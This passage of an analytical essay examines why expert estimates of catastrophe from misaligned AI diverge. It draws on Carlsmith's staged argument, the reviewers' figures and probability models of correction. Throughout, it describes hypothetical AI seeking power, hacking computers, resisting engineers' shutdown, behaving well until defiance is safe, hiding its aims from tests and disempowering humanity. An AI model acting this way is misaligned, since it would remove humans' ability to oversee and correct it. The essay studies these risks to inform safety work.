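# Why expert estimates of catastrophe given misaligned AI differ by orders of magnitude

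## What is being estimated, and how to measure a disagreement about it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Developers cannot write goals directly into current systems. They mostly train them by selecting for good measured results, so a system can do well in tests and still have picked up a goal that nobody wanted. If a company or government gave such a system real power to act, some researchers think catastrophe would be nearly certain, while others put the chance well below one percent. However, most published figures are estimates of the broader chance that AI causes a catastrophe at all, and researchers define catastrophe in several ways.

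### The condition and the outcome

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a fault in its objectives makes it send electricity only to town A during certain storms. The system is misaligned and town B may suffer badly, but the fault doesn't threaten humanity. Now suppose the system can also plan ahead, and that it breaks into outside computers to get more processing power and resists the engineers who try to take it off the grid. Carlsmith calls this misaligned power-seeking. He argues that power helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well in pursuit of a wrong goal will tend to seek power.

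Misalignment is different from ordinary error. A system that tries to make money for its owner but loses it by misjudging a share price has the right goal and too little skill. A misaligned system has the wrong goal but can be very skilled, and that skill makes it hard to stop.

In the grid story, the engineers might regain control within the hour. Copies of the system might instead do damage across a continent for months before anyone contained them, or people might never regain control of the grid or of much else. All three endings involve a misaligned deployment, meaning that someone has put a misaligned system to use, inside or outside the organisation that built it, with real power to act. Only the last involves an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. One route to such a loss is disempowerment, in which humans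 as a whole permanently lose the ability to decide their own future.

### Overall and conditional risk

Let M stand for misaligned deployment and C for an existential catastrophe that AI causes. The overall risk is then

P(C) = P(M) · P(C|M) + P(not M) · P(C|not M)

The conditional estimate, P(C|M), read as "the probability of C given M", is the chance of catastrophe once a misaligned system is in use. The second half of the formula covers catastrophes without any misaligned system, such as a government using an obedient system to do enormous harm. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the total the same way around a different event and point out that an analyst can drop the second half only by assuming outright that it is zero. Carlsmith's figures cover only misaligned power-seeking.

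Suppose two people both say that misalignment contributes 5% to the overall risk, which each calculates by multiplying the chance that a misaligned system is deployed by the chance that its deployment leads to catastrophe. One puts these at 5% and 100%, and the other at 50% and 10%. They agree on the total but differ by a factor of ten on how likely catastrophe is after deployment. Only the second has good reason to fund work on detecting and repairing failures after deployment, since the first thinks repair never works.

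One person can give quite different estimates for the two quantities, as Carlsmith did. In 2021 he put the overall risk by 2070 at about 5%, and the following year he raised that to more than 10%. In a shortened version of the 2021 argument, he gave 20% for catastrophe on a condition close to M: powerful systems are feasible, and misaligned ones are much easier to build than aligned ones while still looking attractive to deploy.

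The reverse also happens, and it matters more for the gap between experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a Forecasting Research Institute study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared a group worried about AI with a group of sceptics. Their median overall estimates for existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. We can set aside the second half of the formula for now. If both groups gave misaligned deployment a 50% chance, their conditional estimates would be 50% and 0.2%, and they would disagree only about what follows deployment. If both groups instead held a conditional estimate of 25%, the worried group would have to consider misaligned deployment certain and the sceptics would have to give it a 0.4% chance. They would then disagree only about whether misaligned deployment happens. The overall estimates are compatible with either explanation.

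An estimate of the overall probability of catastrophe, P(C), limits how high the probability of catastrophe given misaligned deployment, P(C|M), can be. Misalignment cannot contribute more than the total, so P(C|M) can be no larger than P(C) divided by P(M), the probability of misaligned deployment. A sceptic who puts P(C) at 0.1% and P(M) at 50% or more must put P(C|M) at 0.2% or less. With the same P(C), a sceptic who puts P(M) at 1% can put P(C|M) as high as 10%.

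Rosenberg and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to a different condition, the answer to a forecasting question. In their example, a sceptic has an overall estimate of 1% and sees a 20% chance that the answer will be yes. The sceptic's estimate would rise to 3.37% if the answer were yes and fall to 0.41% if it were no. The average of these two estimates, weighted by 20% and 80%, is the original 1%. Someone with a low overall estimate can therefore have a conditional estimate several times higher.

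### Choices that move the number

**What counts as misaligned.** Carlsmith calls a system fully aligned if its objectives would not make it misbehave on any physically possible input, and practically aligned if they would not make it misbehave on the inputs it will actually receive. A system that would grab power only in circumstances that never arise is practically aligned but not fully aligned. Carlsmith states his forecasts in terms of practical alignment.

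A broader definition of misalignment makes the condition more common and the conditional estimate lower. Imagine ten equally likely futures that contain a misaligned deployment. In nine of them the worst fault is like the one in the storms, and in one the system seeks power. Suppose power-seeking leads to catastrophe 40% of the time and the milder faults never do. The conditional estimate is then 40% for someone who counts only power-seeking as misalignment and 4% for someone who counts every fault. Their estimates differ by a factor of ten even though they believe the same things about the world.

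**How much power the system has.** The grid system is far less dangerous if it can only recommend settings to a human operator. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, describe a system's surroundings using three features. The deployment context is the task and the setting in which the system performs it. Affordances are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and permissions are what it has authority to do with them. The system's abilities also matter. Carlsmith considers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that understand what power would do for their plans. Someone who pictures an office assistant with access to a calendar will give a lower estimate than someone who pictures thousands of copies running a country's infrastructure, even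 if neither states that assumption.

Estimates differ in the endpoint they use. Carlsmith's argument ends with the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, which he thought 95% likely to be an existential catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute used a narrower endpoint, asking participants to forecast either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" beginning before 2100. In such a collapse, world output stays below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the human population stays below one million, for at least a million consecutive years.

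A future in which billions of people live comfortably under AI systems that nobody can overrule or remove meets Carlsmith's description of disempowerment but not the institute's definition of existential catastrophe. At least one participant in the institute's study, a member of the worried group, drew this distinction and lowered their forecast after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover". A person's estimate on the institute's definition is therefore likely to be lower than their estimate for disempowerment.

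Extinction is also harder to argue for than the other outcomes. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish it from irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and note that people are geographically scattered and vary widely in how much they depend on modern infrastructure. A process that ruined every major institution would still need some further mechanism to kill the survivors.

Definitions of the looser phrase "loss of control" also differ. Stix and colleagues reviewed them and found that the International AI Safety Report describes a loss with no clear way to regain control, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI allows that it may be reversible. Their own scale runs from deviations that people can easily contain to a strict loss of control, which they illustrate with extinction. They leave disempowerment off the scale because they consider it too uncertain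 to place.

The estimates cover different periods, with Carlsmith's ending in 2070 and the institute's in 2100. Carlsmith says that a later date would raise his figure, as would assuming that sufficiently advanced systems get built. Calendar deadlines suit a conditional estimate poorly, because a system deployed in 2068 would have only two years to cause a catastrophe by 2070. It is better to count from deployment, over a long enough period. Carlsmith observes that a misaligned system with long-term aims may have reason to behave well long after deployment, for as long as open defiance carries too great a risk of correction, so an estimate covering only the first five years could miss most of the danger.

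Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that estimates with different conditions, endpoints or horizons cannot be directly combined. The same caution applies to stating the size of the gap between such estimates, because that requires subtracting or dividing them.

### Three measures of a gap

The simplest measure is the difference in percentage points, which is 24.9 for estimates of 0.1% and 25%. The second is the ratio, here 250. Orders of magnitude express ratios in powers of ten, so two estimates are two orders apart when one is a hundred times the other.

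The third measure is the gap between two people's log-odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the base-ten logarithm of the odds, log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). A gap of 1 therefore means a tenfold difference in odds. The worried group's 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and the sceptics' 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. The worried group's odds are 333 times the sceptics', so the gap is about 2.5.

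The first three rows below use medians of overall estimates from the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, and the last row is a made-up comparison.

| Outcome | Lower and higher estimate | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds gap | Ratio of the chances of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.1% and 25% | 24.9 | 250 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Over 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 1% and 32% | 31 | 32 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
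| A wider set of severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% and 40% | 10 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Illustration near certainty | 90% and 99% | 9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 10 |

The wider set of outcomes in the third row includes extinction, the loss of half the population through misalignment, and a fall in human well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The groups are close on every measure when the outcome is broader and the horizon longer, but because both changed at once, the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

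Rosenberg and colleagues describe the two groups as closer on mass death (the second row) than on existential catastrophe. That is true of the ratio between their estimates, which falls from 250-fold to 32-fold, but the gap in percentage points grows from 24.9 to 31. Percentage points are often the better guide to how much to spend on prevention, because the expected loss rises in direct proportion to the probability. Even a large gap in percentage points may not change the decision, though. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying were both "too damn high" and should lead to the same policy response.

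A weakness of ratios is that they depend heavily on how small a number someone is willing to write down. Within the sceptical group, initial forecasts of existential catastrophe ranged from 0.0000001% to 3%, more than seven orders of magnitude, although everyone in the group thought the event very unlikely. Ratios also depend on the choice of average. The 250-fold gap between the groups shrinks to about 53-fold when their means, 0.54% and 28.4%, are compared.

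When two estimates of the chance of catastrophe are both high, their ratio barely reflects how much they disagree. Estimates of 90% and 99% differ by a factor of 1.1, yet the first gives humanity ten times the chance of survival. No two estimates above 50% can differ by more than a factor of two, however much the implied odds of survival differ. "Orders of magnitude" therefore describes disagreement at the low end, where one person says one in a thousand and another says one in four. Log-odds treat both ends of the scale alike, because switching from the chance of catastrophe to the chance of survival only reverses the sign.

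All three measures take the stated probabilities at face value. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suspects that part of the disagreement comes from imprecise terms. He compares the problem to estimating the chance of rolling a star on a six-sided die after seeing only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The visible faces suggest a chance of one in three, but half of the die is unknown. Lohn proposes asking experts for three quantities that add up to one: their certainty that catastrophe will come, their certainty that it will not, and their ignorance. The implied probability of catastrophe is the first certainty divided by the sum of the two certainties.

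On that scheme, a sceptic who assigns 0.0005 to catastrophe, 0.4995 to no catastrophe and 0.5 to ignorance arrives at an estimate of 0.1%. A worried expert who assigns the same 0.0005 to catastrophe, but 0.0015 to no catastrophe and 0.998 to ignorance, arrives at 25%. Their estimates differ 250-fold only because they assign different weights to the case against catastrophe and to their own ignorance. Lohn presents this as a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the two groups for these quantities. He infers from their stated reasons that they probably also differ over the case for catastrophe.

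## Stage-by-stage estimates and where they diverge

Carlsmith broke his argument into six premises and gave a probability for each, so that disagreements would be easier to locate. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker where he worked, then asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. The last three premises mostly concern what happens after deployment, so the answers to those show fairly directly what people expect once a misaligned system is in use.

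### The six premises

Carlsmith calls the powerful systems he has in mind APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. All six premises have a deadline of 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways on any input they would meet in use than to build ones that would, but that still look superficially attractive to deploy (40%).
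4. Some deployed APS systems meet inputs on which faulty objectives lead them to seek power in unintended and high-impact ways, together causing, say, more than $1 trillion of damage in 2021 dollars (65%).
5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in total, until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity (40%).
6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The six figures multiply to about 5%, which was Carlsmith's overall estimate in 2021. The first three multiply to 21% and the last three to 25%. Open Philanthropy labelled the last three stages high-impact failures, disempowerment and catastrophe, and the 25% is the closest figure in the exercise to an estimate of catastrophe given misaligned AI.

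The 25% figure is only an approximation, because premise 3 compares how hard two kinds of system are to build and could be true even if everyone is too careful to deploy the dangerous kind. Deployment comes in only with premise 4, so Carlsmith's 65% covers both the chance that someone deploys a misaligned APS system and the chance that such systems then do a trillion dollars of damage. If he thought deployment was 80% likely at that point, for instance, his estimate for catastrophe given deployment would be 25% divided by 0.8, or 31%. The product of the three stages is therefore a lower limit on his estimate for catastrophe given deployment, at least in worlds where the first three premises hold.

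Multiplying only the disempowerment and catastrophe estimates gives an upper limit of 38%, because this treats the trillion dollars of damage as certain. Carlsmith's conditional estimate must lie between 25% and 38%. The lower figure is close to the 20% from his shortened argument, which did not assume strong incentives to build APS systems.

Neither limit covers misaligned deployments in worlds where premise 3 is false. For example, alignment might be fairly easy, but a careless developer might still get it wrong. Carlsmith doubts that such cases account for most of the risk.

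### The estimates side by side

Twelve reviewers allowed Open Philanthropy to publish their answers, two of them anonymously. David Thorstad, Ben Levinstein, Christian Tarsney and David Wallace are philosophers. Neel Nanda studies the inner workings of neural networks, Ben Garfinkel works on AI governance, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland forecast AI progress. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Aschenbrenner (2021) described himself as less steeped in the debate about AI.

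Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked from Carlsmith's shorter version. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he directly estimated a 95% chance of catastrophe from deployed misaligned systems. His guesses for the separate stages were 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 90%.

Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. Twenty-one superforecasters first made forecasts alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their final updates in May 2023. Their row in the table shows the median at each stage.

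| | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product of all three | Product of last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Superforecasters | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 10% | 90% | 70% | 6.3% | 63% |
| Aschenbrenner | 65% | 20% | 50% | 6.5% | 10% |
| Garfinkel | 50% | 30% | 75% | 11% | 23% |
| Tarsney | 40% | 50% | 80% | 16% | 40% |
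| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 95% | 25% | 38% |
| Levinstein | 80% | 50% | 90% | 36% | 45% |
| Nanda | 63% | 64% | 98% | 40% | 63% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 95% | 68% | 76% |
| Kokotajlo | 90% | 95% | 98% | 84% | 93% |
| Soares | – | – | – | 95% (direct) | – |

Wallace is missing because he gave no estimate for catastrophe. He gave 95% for high-impact failures and 75% for disempowerment, which multiply to 71%. If he thought disempowerment was almost certain to be catastrophic, his estimate would be close to Lifland's.

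The other omitted reviewer is an anonymous computer scientist, who gave more than 80% to high-impact failures, far less than 1% to disempowerment and far less than 0.1% to catastrophe. Those figures multiply to less than 0.001%, but the reviewer may have misread the last question as asking for the overall chance of catastrophe. Taken literally, the answer implies that if nearly all humans permanently lost power, it would almost never be an existential catastrophe. Even without that figure, this reviewer is at the sceptical end with Thorstad.

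Soares's estimate in the table is about 650 times Thorstad's, a difference of nearly three orders of magnitude. Without Thorstad, the individual reviewers' estimates range from 6.3% to 95%, a factor of 15. So most of the people who worked through the argument stage by stage are within little more than one order of magnitude of each other. The much larger gaps come from including Thorstad, the superforecasters and the computer scientist.

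Assuming the first three premises are true removes much of the disagreement about overall risk. Thorstad put the overall chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 0.00002%, while Kokotajlo put it at 65%, a gap of more than six orders of magnitude. They disagreed sharply about premise 3, which Thorstad gave a 0.1% chance and Kokotajlo gave 75%. If the first three premises are assumed, the products of their estimates for the remaining premises differ by less than three orders of magnitude.

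Some reviewers distrusted the totals they got by multiplying stage estimates. In the discussion under *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Garfinkel wrote that he was surprised his six estimates implied 0.4%, and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of percent. Kokotajlo wrote there that his real view was somewhat more pessimistic than the product of his own estimates, which is 44%, compared with his stated 65%. Lifland, in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and Soares both thought that Carlsmith's way of dividing up the argument pushes estimates down.

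### Would a misaligned system do a trillion dollars of damage?

Carlsmith gave high-impact failures a 65% probability because the earlier premises imply that developers are building systems that would seek power if deployed, and that some developers are tempted to deploy them. He expected less responsible developers to go ahead, pressuring others to follow. The remaining 35% came mainly from the possibility of warning shots, smaller incidents that show people the danger in time. He also thought the systems might have limited abilities or short-term aims, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid mistakes on that scale.

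The anonymous software engineer had much more confidence in warning shots and the corrections that follow them, and gave only 10%. This reviewer also thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading, because far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Tarsney gave 40% and was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about avoiding large failures.

Kokotajlo instead estimated 90%. He thought much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, and he saw many ways suitable ones might never come. Nanda's estimate was close to Carlsmith's, but he thought Carlsmith's discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on bias. He would have preferred a separate premise for warning shots.

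Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 65%. He found damage on the scale of climate change quite plausible, since a committed terrorist group could already do a lot of harm without powerful AI. But he was much more optimistic than Carlsmith about what would happen after such damage.

### Would the damage grow into disempowerment?

Carlsmith estimated a 40% chance that misaligned AI causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. He thought this outcome was far from inevitable because societies recover from losses of that size. By his reckoning, a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and one estimate he cites puts the cost of Covid-19 in the United States at $16 trillion. Recovery would be especially plausible if AI abilities improved slowly enough for people to learn from each incident. But he also thought that a world with this much damage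 from misaligned systems would already be in serious trouble.

Aschenbrenner halved that figure. He compared a misaligned system to a powerful country or company whose aims conflict with everyone else's, and argued that competition usually keeps such agents in check. He expected a misaligned APS system to appear in a world already full of other capable AI, some of it built to defend against hacking or to fight hostile systems. Governments could also cut off its computing power by intercepting shipments of chips or bombing data centres. He said these checks could fail if many systems deceived people in a coordinated way over a long period, or if one system's abilities rose so suddenly that nobody could respond.

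Carlsmith replied that competition among AI systems does not by itself protect humans. He asked Aschenbrenner to imagine several powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. The systems hold one another in check, but humans can no longer compete with any of them. Similarly, no single person rules the world, but chimpanzees are still at the mercy of people. Carlsmith argued that humans would have to stay competitive themselves, either by using aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones or through other advantages, such as control over computing power. He thought those other advantages would mostly just give humans more time, and he guessed that he and Aschenbrenner disagreed mainly about this.

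Levinstein also wanted more attention to the balance between aligned and misaligned systems and to advantages humans might have besides intelligence. His estimate was 50%, partly because he also thought people might hand over power voluntarily. The two reviewers considered many of the same mechanisms, but their estimates differ by a factor of 2.5.

At the pessimistic end, Soares thought that very few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If AI abilities pass through that range quickly, the first enormous failure will probably kill everyone. He also expected people not to act on any warning they did get. His example was the coronavirus pandemic, which cost $10 trillion and was a warning about biological risk. He did not expect it to end research on making viruses more infectious or deadly.

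In reply, Carlsmith described an AI system that crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before governments stop it by shutting down the internet. He thought such a disaster would lead to bans on research and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that a disaster like this might change attitudes, but he thought it unlikely, because a system capable of so much would probably succeed completely. Carlsmith was sympathetic to the idea that enormous damage and full disempowerment tend to come together, and wrote that he had been considering a revised figure for disempowerment to reflect this.

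Thorstad's 0.5% reflects scepticism that humanity would lose power permanently. It is 80 times smaller than Carlsmith's estimate and 190 times smaller than Kokotajlo's, and it widens the range more than any other number in the table.

Part of the disagreement may come from uncertainty about what counts as disempowerment. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Garfinkel found it hard to say which futures qualify. Human extinction clearly does, and so does a government of AI systems that imprisons or ignores people. He was less sure about a world run by computer emulations of human brains, as in Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*. Carlsmith answered that it would depend on whether the emulations count as human and how intentional the change was. Garfinkel's 30% and Carlsmith's 40% may therefore describe slightly different events.

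### Would disempowerment be a catastrophe?

Every individual in the table gave at least a 50% chance that a future taken from humans by AI systems without their consent would be a catastrophe, meaning drastically worse than the futures humans could otherwise have reached. Most gave 90% or more.

Aschenbrenner gave two reasons for his 50%. He expected people to resist, and probably stop, a system with terrible aims, so any system that did take over would more likely have faults that seemed minor. His example was a system that maximises economic output, correctly understood, and neglects opera. He also thought AI systems might develop good values of their own, as humans did through the blind process of evolution.

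Aschenbrenner's 50% is hard to combine with his 20% for disempowerment, which he wrote already mostly covered catastrophic disempowerment and left out milder kinds. If the 20% covered only catastrophic cases, multiplying it by 50% would reduce the estimate twice for the same reason, and leaving out the 50% would raise his product from 6.5% to 13%. He noticed that his views no longer fit the framework at this point.

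Carlsmith rejected both reasons. He thought that in most cases of disempowerment, people would badly want to stop what was happening but be unable to. He also denied that greater intelligence brings better values. His report argued that a system built to lose at chess would not come to see winning as right as it grew more intelligent. Tarsney raised the possibility that in some of these futures humans ought to have given the systems power but refused. That would make the loss of human control less of a tragedy, and he gave 80%.

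The superforecasters' 40% is the table's lowest figure for this stage. Carlsmith considers this question substantially one of philosophy and ethics, which gives him less reason to defer to people with a good record of predicting events. Two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen after deployment and still give different figures because they value the result differently.

### How much of the gap lies at each stage

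Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is about 50 times the superforecasters' 0.5%. His estimate is 2.6 times theirs for high-impact failures, 8 times for disempowerment and 2.4 times for catastrophe. These ratios multiply to give the overall gap, so their logarithms add up, and we can use them to compare how much each stage contributes. On that scale, disempowerment accounts for 53% of the gap, and the other two stages for a little under a quarter each. The catastrophe stage is partly an ethical matter. Without it, the gap shrinks to about 21-fold, and disempowerment accounts for just over two-thirds of it.

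The gap in overall estimates is much smaller. The superforecasters gave 1% and Carlsmith 5%, a factor of five. The superforecasters thought the first three premises more likely than he did. Their estimates of 80%, 90% and 58% multiply to 42%, twice his 21%. But they were much more optimistic about how the dangerous situation would end if it arose. These differences partly cancel, so most of the disagreement about how it would end doesn't show in the overall figures.

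The 50-fold figure is uncertain because the middle forecaster at one stage may not be the middle forecaster at the next, so multiplying the medians may not give the group's median overall estimate. The superforecasters' six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their direct answer was 1%. Dividing that 1% by the 42% for the first three premises gives 2.4% for the last three, which makes Carlsmith's estimate for those premises only ten times theirs.

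The superforecasters also made a separate forecast that implies a still higher figure. They put a 6% chance on existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, assuming that AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across most intellectual work, exists by 2070. AGI could exist without anyone deploying a misaligned version, so if this kind of catastrophe requires a misaligned deployment, the chance of catastrophe given such a deployment must be at least 6%. That is 12 times the product of their three medians. Some of the difference may come from the later deadline and some from AGI being defined differently from an APS system. A later deadline would also raise Carlsmith's estimate, so we can't tell from this comparison how large the gap would be by 2200.

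The same kind of breakdown works for a whole group, using the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the logarithms of people's probabilities at each stage. The table below gives each stage's share of the summed variances for the ten individuals with a separate figure at every stage. This excludes the superforecasters' medians and Soares, but adding Soares's guesses for the separate stages barely changes the shares.

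| People included | High-impact failures | Disempowerment | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| Without Thorstad | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| Without Thorstad and the anonymous engineer | 20% | 66% | 13% |

When everyone is included, disempowerment contributes the most to the divergence, mainly because of Thorstad's 0.5%. Without him, high-impact failures contribute the most, mainly because of the engineer's 10%. Without either of them, disempowerment is first again. Because the ranking depends so much on these two people, we can't use it to tell which of the two stages divides experts more in general.

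The two stages also shouldn't be separated too sharply. Carlsmith counted warning shots as a reason to doubt high-impact failures and the correction of early failures as a reason to doubt disempowerment, but both depend on people noticing trouble and acting in time. The engineer applied nearly all of this optimism to the first stage and Aschenbrenner applied his to the second, so they disagree sharply at each stage. But their overall chances of disempowerment, once the first three premises hold, are close, at 9% and 13%.

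Among individuals, the catastrophe stage contributes little to the disagreement in every version of the calculation. This part of the result is more reliable, although it comes from only ten people. They disagreed mostly about whether anyone would stop misaligned systems before humans lost power for good. For the superforecasters, however, the catastrophe stage accounts for more than a fifth of their gap from Carlsmith.

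The ten are not a random sample of experts either, because Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask and an academic economist who also wrote a review declined to make it public. Individual answers are unstable too. Carlsmith reported that his central estimate of overall risk varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he tried low and high values for his premises, the total ranged from about 1% to 40%, a spread nearly as wide as the 50-fold gap between him and the superforecasters.

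### Carlsmith's response and later views

The superforecasters' review changed Carlsmith's view only somewhat. He found little in their written arguments to persuade him, and he was unsure how much weight to give their numbers alone, especially on long-term questions, where their record is less proven. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider the risk lower than he does.

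He did accept that the result was evidence against his view. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried. How much less depended on what he had expected, and he thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely anyway. He also allowed that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it, so their estimates could be good even if their written arguments were unpersuasive.

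These figures date from 2021 to 2023, so they don't reflect what AI systems have done since. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate in 2022 without giving new figures for the separate premises, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about misaligned deployment or about what would follow it.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), Thorstad argues that nobody has defended instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, strongly enough to support the argument for catastrophe. This objection applies most directly to the difficulty of alignment, where he had given 0.1%, and to whether misaligned systems would seek power at all. His 0.5% for disempowerment was for a later step, and assumed that systems had already sought power and done enormous damage. A reader could therefore accept his argument about instrumental convergence and still give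 a much higher conditional estimate for disempowerment than he did.

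## How multiplying uncertain stages widens the gap

Experts who disagree only mildly about each stage can end up far apart when they multiply their estimates, and the gap is widest when the same people are the most optimistic at every stage. The variance shares calculated for Carlsmith's reviewers don't account for some reviewers being consistently optimistic or pessimistic, because they treat each stage separately.

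### How disagreements add up

Suppose that catastrophe requires n stages, and that an expert gives them the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each assuming that the earlier stages have happened. Multiplying these gives the expert's estimate, P. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

log P = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

If we compare many experts, the variance of log P measures how far apart their estimates are. The variance of a sum is the sum of the separate variances plus twice the covariance of every pair:

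Var(log P) = Σ Var(log pᵢ) + 2 Σ Cov(log pᵢ, log pⱼ)

The second sum counts each pair of stages once. The covariance of two stages is positive if experts who give a high probability for one tend to give a high probability for the other, negative if they tend to give a low probability for the other, and zero if their estimates for the two stages are unrelated.

The formula gets simpler if every stage has the same variance, σ², and every pair of stages has the same correlation, ρ, which is the covariance rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

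Var(log P) = nσ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The standard deviation is the square root of this variance. It equals σ√n if experts' leanings are unrelated across stages (ρ = 0), and nσ if optimists are equally optimistic throughout (ρ = 1). Over six stages, the estimates spread about 2.4 times as widely as at one stage if leanings are unrelated, and six times as widely if they are consistent. Because the scale is logarithmic, a spread of half an order of magnitude at each stage becomes three orders of magnitude with consistent leanings.

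For example, suppose one expert gives every stage a probability of 0.9 and another gives every stage 0.5, neither of which is extreme. At a single stage, their estimates differ by a factor of 1.8. After three stages, their overall estimates are 73% and 12.5%, which differ by a factor of about 6. After six stages, they are 53% and 1.6%, which differ by a factor of 34.

If they still differ by a factor of 1.8 at every stage, but a coin toss at each stage decides which of them is more worried, their typical gap after six stages is only about 4-fold. If each is more worried at exactly three stages, they both arrive at 9%, and the totals alone don't show that they disagree.

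With two exceptions, Carlsmith's reviewers seem fairly consistent in giving either high or low estimates across stages. For the ten people with separate figures for the last three stages, covariances between stages make up only 14% of the variance in the product, because Thorstad and the anonymous engineer each gave one very low answer and at least one high one. Among the other eight, covariances make up 49%. Their tendency to be high or low across stages therefore contributes about as much to their disagreement about the product as their separate disagreements about each stage combined, although eight people are too few to say whether this holds more widely.

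An expert's estimates can lean the same way at several stages without being biased. Someone who expects AI abilities to rise suddenly has reason to doubt both that warning shots will come and that people will contain the damage if none do. A disagreement about one question can therefore affect the estimates at several stages.

Multiplication doesn't explain all of the largest gaps, though. Thorstad's low figure comes mostly from giving one stage a probability of 0.5%. Mild pessimism about the other stages wouldn't produce that number, however many there were.

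### A model with repeated chances of correction

A simple model shows how the same thing can happen after a misaligned deployment. Suppose people get n chances of correction, meaning occasions on which they could notice the misaligned system and stop it before the harm is permanent. Each chance succeeds with probability c, and catastrophe follows only if all of them fail. If the chances are independent, the conditional estimate is

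P(C|M) = (1 − c)ⁿ

The model and its inputs are made up for illustration. With three chances, an optimist who sets c at 0.9 gets 0.1%, and a pessimist who sets it at 0.3 gets 34%. These results are about as far apart as the median overall estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, 0.1% and 25%. The gap is this wide even though the pessimist thinks each chance has a fair prospect of working and the optimist expects one in ten to fail.

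Each failed chance is a stage, and each additional stage multiplies the gap between these two people's estimates by seven. People can also agree about c but disagree about n. If two people both put c at 0.5, but one expects a single chance of correction and the other expects ten, their estimates are 50% and about 0.1%.

The number of chances to correct a misaligned AI, n, depends largely on how suddenly AI abilities rise. If they rise gradually, early systems may fail in ways that people survive and learn from. A sudden rise may leave no time for this. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that developers must align it on the "first critical try", because people can no longer interfere once it has taken over. They take this idea from Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. On this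 view, deploying such a system misaligned leaves few or no chances to correct it, and if there are none (n = 0), the formula gives 100%.

In his replies to Soares in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith expects more chances to correct problems, because developers will probably try systems in limited settings, learn what goes wrong, and reduce a system's influence when they see problems. He thought it misleading to imagine a "big red deploy button" that people press with almost no idea of what will happen. He allowed that any one extension of a system's influence could still be fatal.

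**How likely each chance is to work.** The value of c depends on how well people monitor AI systems and how well companies and governments act on the findings. Sienicki and Sienicki describe one possible intervention in which people detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then intervene, though these steps may overlap. If each of the four steps has a 90% chance of success, assuming the earlier ones worked, the whole intervention has about a 66% chance.

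Three interventions of this kind would all fail about 4% of the time, roughly 40 times the 0.1% that results if each complete intervention has a 90% chance of success. Two people could therefore both say that humans have a 90% chance of getting it right, yet give failure estimates that differ by more than an order of magnitude, because one means a single step and the other means a complete intervention.

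The formula assumes that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That would be wrong if misaligned systems cooperated, or if one system could hide its aims from every test. Sienicki and Sienicki add that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure, institutions or sources of information.

We can let r be the probability that a single shared cause decides all the chances at once, so that they either all succeed or all fail:

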